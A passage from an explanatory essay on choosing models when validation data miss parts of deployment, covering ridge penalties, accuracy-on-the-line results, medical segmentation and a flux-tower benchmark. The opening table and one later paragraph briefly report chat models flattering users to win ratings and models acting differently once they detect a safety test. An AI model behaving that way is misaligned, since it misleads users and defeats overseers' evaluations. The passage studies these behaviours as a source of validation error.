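| Driving models | Situations that the model's own driving creates | Closeness to a human's path | Small errors compound | Predicted | Let the model drive in a simulator |
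| Recommenders and loan scorecards | Items never shown, applicants refused | Likeness to the old recommender, or difference from the old scorecard | The old system determined which outcomes exist | Predicted | Show or approve some cases at random |
| Weather forecasts | Record-breaking weather | Low average squared error | Averaging over possible outcomes makes forecasts too mild | Predicted, and true of single forecasts but mostly not of AI ensembles | Score probabilities over all cases |
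| Chat assistants | Slow harm, long conversations, actions | Quick approval, safe first replies | Agreement raises ratings, and much safety training covers only chat | Flattery explained afterwards, mixed results for actions | Test for flattery, long conversations and agent tasks |
| Recognisable safety tests | Behaviour when nothing looks like a test | Caution during tests | Recognising a test changes behaviour | Predicted, with conflicting evidence on the direction | Replay real conversations |

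The direction of the error was easiest to predict for driving models and loan scorecards, because developers know what determined which cases the validation data covered. A human steered the recorded cars, and the old scorecard decided who got a loan. Protein engineers know which variants they measured, but not whether the pattern in those variants holds for others.

### What changes the direction

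A gap that hurts every candidate about equally doesn't change the ranking, as when Nagarsekar and colleagues moved the difficult compounds into deployment. Ranking errors occur only when some candidates have a property that others lack, such as some nuPlan planners' reliance on the car's own motion.

How missing outcomes are treated can by itself reverse the direction of the error, as it does between recommenders and loan scorecards. The same choice arises in the junction tests in LaWanle, which counted a car that never reached the junction as having failed the turn. This helped the retrained openpilot model on Odyssey. The rule makes sense for a developer who cares about the whole drive, but it confuses one who wants to know which model turns better. Weather researchers make a similar choice when they score only record-breaking days.

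It also matters whether the candidates are fixed or adapt to the test. The 48 protein networks in each run came from a fixed list of settings, so the bias against wide networks stayed the same however often the team looked at the scores. But a chat model trained on thumbs-up ratings learns to get more of them, and a model that can detect that it is being tested can behave differently during the test. For such models, a good match between validation and deployment last year is poor evidence of a good match now.

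### When the ranking survives a shift

Many gaps in validation coverage do almost no harm to model selection. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They tested each model on held-out images from its training source and on images from other sources, then used R² to measure how closely the two accuracies followed a straight line, with 1 meaning that every model lies exactly on the line.

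| Training images | Shifted test images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kind of photographs with random noise added | 0.44 |

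On the new CIFAR-10 photographs, changing a model's size, regularisation, optimizer settings or training time only moved it along the line, so a developer who tuned those settings by ordinary validation would have lost very little accuracy.

The fits use a *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy with the z-score that has that share of a bell curve below it. Miller and colleagues explain the straight lines with a simple model of two classes of points in d dimensions, each scattered evenly around its own centre with standard deviation σ. In deployment, the distance between the centres shrinks by a factor α, the scatter changes by a factor γ, and the centres also move by an amount β in a random direction. If z is a linear classifier's accuracy on the probit scale before the shift, its accuracy afterwards is

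z′ = (α/γ) z + (β/γσ) c,

where c is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so c is typically only about 1/√d and every classifier lies close to the same line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 82% and one with 95% falls to 88%. Both scores were too high, and the order was right.

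This no longer holds when the shift affects the candidates differently. If deployment changes a feature that one classifier uses heavily and another ignores, c differs between them and the order can flip. Under the theory, it is therefore more useful to ask whether deployment changes something that separates the candidates than to ask how different deployment will be.

### When better validation accuracy means worse deployment accuracy

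Miller and colleagues found one dataset, Camelyon17, where validation accuracy was almost useless for predicting accuracy at a new hospital. It contains images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals in the training data were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate at a new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at the same images more closely. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds for each and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, changing the number of passes moved accuracy at the familiar hospitals and at the new one in opposite directions. Accuracy varied little at the familiar hospitals, so the team also trained classifiers that had to rely on different features from one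 another, which made the inverse trend obvious.

When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the trend disappeared. Earlier studies had missed such trends in a similar way. A study that first tunes every model for validation accuracy discards the models that could reveal a trade-off. Teney and colleagues found inverse trends, of varying strength, on four of five further datasets. It is hard to say how common these trends are elsewhere.

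Label noise is one known cause of a negative correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region gave a misleading clue to the label. They also corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher validation accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted images. The correlation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when networks trained on noisy labels stopped short of fitting all of them.

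A network can only memorise a wrong label by using features unrelated to the right one, and those features can change in deployment. In a simple simulation, more training data always raised validation accuracy, but when the labels were noisy it lowered deployment accuracy because it added more wrong labels to memorise. Corrupting half the labels is extreme, and in a second experiment, on coloured digits, small amounts of noise left the correlation between validation and deployment accuracy positive. But the conditions are easy to check. If a developer has noisy labels, a model that fits the training set perfectly and a suspected misleading clue, they have reason to expect validation to favour too much fitting.

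### How a shift can move the best penalty

*Ridge regression* gives an unusually exact account of when validation still finds the best setting. It fits a linear model to n examples by choosing the coefficients b that minimise

(1/n) Σ (y − x·b)² + λ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty λ controls how strongly the method shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and developers usually choose it by cross-validation.

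Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, start from the case where the true coefficients have no preferred direction, meaning that each is an independent random draw with the same spread. If only the inputs change in deployment, and the relationship between x and y stays the same, the best penalty on average is

λ* = (p/n) × (σ²/α²).

Here p is the number of features, σ² is the variance of the noise in y, and α² is now the expected sum of the squared true coefficients. With 200 features, 1,000 examples and α² twice σ², the best penalty is 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on the deployment inputs, so ordinary cross-validation can still find the best penalty.

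The reason is clearest when the coefficients and noise are normally distributed. Ridge regression with this penalty then gives the best estimate of the coefficients from the data, and so the best prediction for every input. A different mix of inputs can change the average error, but it doesn't change which penalty is best.

Real coefficients usually have preferred directions, which can change the best penalty. The best λ can even be negative, which enlarges the coefficients instead of shrinking them, if there are more features than examples, the noise is low, and the signal lies mostly in directions where deployment inputs vary a lot.

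A change in the relationship itself has a simpler effect. Validation leads to too much regularisation when the relationship is stronger outside the slice, and too little when it is weaker. Suppose there is one feature with an average square of 1, a true coefficient of β in the slice, no noise and plenty of data. Ridge regression estimates β/(1 + λ), so cross-validation chooses λ = 0. If the coefficient in deployment is 2β, the best λ is −0.5, which doubles the estimate. If it is β/2, the best λ is 1, which halves the estimate.

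The protein results loosely fit this. The network that worked best had less regularisation than the validation winner where the pattern partly continued (Hydrophobic Core), and more dropout where the pattern almost disappeared (Amylase). This is only an analogy, because neural networks aren't ridge regressions.

Patil and colleagues also saw the best penalty change on real images, using ridge regression to predict the value of a handwritten digit. The best penalty was 1.03 on an ordinary test set. It fell to 0.48 when they removed the 4s from the test set, to 0 when they also removed the 3s, and to −0.48 when they also removed the 2s. Most software tries only positive penalties, so a developer using it would not have considered −0.48. The team found these values by looking at test results, and they leave open how a developer could find them without any.

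### Small errors and a large one in medical images

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, and tested them on images from other institutions. They chose every setting by validating on images from the training source and used the outside results only to check those choices. In five of six searches, the chosen setting was not the best on at least one test set.

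With several test sets and nearly equal settings, chance alone will often make the chosen setting fall short of the best one on some set. In one search over learning rates for outlining polyps, the chosen rate trailed the best by 0.005 on one set and 0.009 on another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. Repeating a run with identical settings had changed a score by as much as 0.013, more than either gap. The set with the 0.005 gap came from the same source as the training data, so incomplete coverage can't explain that miss. Averaged over the three polyp sets from other sources, the chosen rate was the best of the four, at 0.757 against 0.744 for the next.

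The expensive error was in the choice between kinds of model. Kutlusan and Li compared U-Nets, a standard design that they trained from scratch, with DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million ordinary images that they adapted to each task. On breast images, validation favoured a U-Net by 0.824 to 0.803. That U-Net then scored 0.646 against 0.713 on one outside set and 0.598 against 0.705 on the other. The breast validation set had only 54 images and had also determined when training stopped, so the validation lead was shaky to begin with. But the adapted network beat both U-Nets on all eight outside sets across the three tasks, even though the two kinds of model were level on familiar polyp images. (One of the eight consists entirely of images that also appear in another.)

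Miller and colleagues also found that pretraining, which exposes candidates to different data, can put models on a different line. This happened with the wildlife cameras but not with the satellite images. Tuning one design by ordinary validation is therefore fairly safe in both studies, but a comparison between designs with different training data is worth checking outside the slice.

### A procedure for predicting the sign

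1. Name the uncovered range and estimate its share of deployment. The share determines how large a difference outside the slice has to be to flip the choice.
2. List what separates the candidates, such as the type of model, its settings, its training data and its source of feedback. If none of this could matter outside the slice, keep the validation ranking.
3. For each difference, find the property that the slice rewards or can't detect. A decision tree's ceiling, for example, costs nothing on inputs below it.
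4. Ask how that property acts outside. This always takes a fact about the world as well as one about the model. The tree's ceiling does harm only if y keeps rising.
5. Write down the predicted sign, the reason for it and the result that would count against it, before looking at any outside scores.
6. Test the prediction on a held-out edge of the slice or on a small sample from deployment.

The fifth step guards against explanations that would fit any result. Someone who saw only the Hydrophobic Core results could plausibly say that validation favours cautious models, and someone who saw only Amylase could just as plausibly say that it favours flexible ones. Distance from the training data isn't enough to predict the sign of the error either. Of the three outside polyp sets, the one furthest from the training images by a standard measure was the easiest.

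An edge test works on the line and the tree. Suppose the developer fits the tree only to x between 0 and 0.75, and tests both models between 0.75 and 1. The tree predicts a constant 0.75 in the test region, where its average squared error is 0.018, against 0.005 for the line. The test gives the right sign but greatly understates the size, since the tree's error between 1 and 2 is 0.33.

A small deployment sample measures the size as well. If the difference in loss between two candidates averages δ and has a standard deviation s from case to case, the developer needs roughly

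(2s/δ)²

cases for the average difference to stand two standard errors from zero. For the line and the tree between 1 and 2, δ is about 0.33 and s about 0.29, so roughly four labelled points are enough. Small differences cost far more to detect. If two classifiers differ by 2 percentage points in accuracy and exactly one of them is right on 10% of cases, the developer needs about 1,000.

### Predicting water loss at the hottest sites

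*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with three tasks, is a good problem for trying the procedure on. Towers at 207 sites measure how much carbon and water move between the land and the air. Scientists need estimates for the rest of the world, so they train models on the tower measurements and apply them elsewhere, using weather and satellite data.

| Task | Test data | Default validation data |
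|---|---|---|
| Time | The same sites in 2019 to 2022 | The year 2018 |
| Place | 40 randomly chosen sites | 20 random sites from the rest |
| Temperature | The 40 sites with the highest average temperature | 20 random sites from the cooler rest |

For time and place, the default validation data differ from the training data much as the test data do. For temperature, they come from new sites, but those sites are not hotter than the training sites.

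One of the seven methods, XGBoost, adds up many small decision trees, so its predictions go flat past the edge of its training data. This might make it less accurate at hot sites, but cooler sites have hot afternoons too, and water loss at a hot site may depend more on how dry the soil is than on temperature. Any prediction about the direction of the validation error for XGBoost is therefore weak. Another method, Group DRO, trains a network to reduce its worst-case training loss instead of its average loss. It should do relatively well at unusual sites, so the natural prediction is that testing at random sites understates its value.

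The table shows errors in weekly water loss at a poorly predicted site (the 90th percentile of sites). The random-site results come from the place task and stand in for the default validation, which also uses random sites.

| Method | Random new sites | Hottest sites |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| CORAL, a network adjusted for shifts in inputs | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary neural network | 4.0 | 4.0 |
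| Group DRO | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Linear regression | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| MMD, another network adjusted for shifts in inputs | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| A constant | 6.9 | 6.6 |

Rank transfer is a respectable-looking 0.67, but the prediction for Group DRO had the wrong sign. Group DRO was close to the leaders at random sites and worse than a constant guess at the hottest ones. XGBoost fell from first to third on weekly errors but had the lowest hourly error at the hottest sites (8.4, against 9.0 for the next best). The evidence against trees is therefore mixed, which is consistent with the weak prediction.

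A developer could easily add an edge test by holding out the 20 hottest of the 167 training sites, choosing a method on those, and then retraining it on all 167. Users of the benchmark may replace the default validation data, and Fries and colleagues leave open whether a better validation set would improve the results. The edge test should detect Group DRO's failure if that failure grows gradually with temperature, but will miss it if it starts only beyond the hottest training site.

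Reweighting the random validation sites towards warmer conditions would fix only part of the problem. Fries and colleagues measured separately how far the inputs shifted and how far the relationship between inputs and water loss changed. The inputs shifted most for temperature and least for time, but the relationship changed markedly for both, and less for place. Random sites understate this change in the relationship, which is the kind of change that moves the best penalty in the one-feature ridge example. Measuring it required outcomes from the hottest sites, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

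### Correcting the choice or collecting data

A developer can reasonably use judgment to overrule the validation score when the mechanism is nearly certain and the leading model is only slightly ahead. If the trend is sure to continue, the developer can choose a linear model over a decision tree without an experiment. When the lead is large or the mechanism is disputed, a predicted direction of error is a reason to collect data, but not yet to overrule the score. Lenders are usually in this position. The old scorecard implies that refused applicants are riskier, but it can't show how well a new scorecard would rank those applicants.

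When two candidates make the same prediction on a case, their losses are equal whatever the outcome, so the developer doesn't need to label that case. In the example of two classifiers that needed 1,000 cases, only the cases where their answers differ need labels, about 100 if the questions are yes-or-no. Averaging the difference in loss over all 1,000 cases, with zero for each unlabeled case, gives the right result.

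*TALK* (2026) applies a related idea to training data for proteins. Given a fixed budget, it selects which accessible variants to measure based on how much each is expected to improve predictions for the target variants. In one test, the measured variants have few mutations and the target variants have more.

A correction can also overshoot, because knowing the direction of an error doesn't tell you its size. In Han and colleagues' overtrained language models, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 improved results after fine-tuning, but raising it further to 1.0 lost some of that gain. In their smaller Llama-2 models, a weight decay of 10 badly damaged pretraining. A company that corrects for flattery by rewarding disagreement also risks overshooting, because users are often right.

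Developers are less likely to overshoot if they use validation only to discard the clearly bad candidates, then use the predicted direction to choose among the rest. Han and colleagues similarly draw their conclusion about higher weight decay only from models with a reasonable pretraining loss. If developers can obtain a sample of deployment data, they should use it to test the validation winner and the next two candidates in the predicted direction. If results improve and then worsen, the middle candidate is the place to stop.
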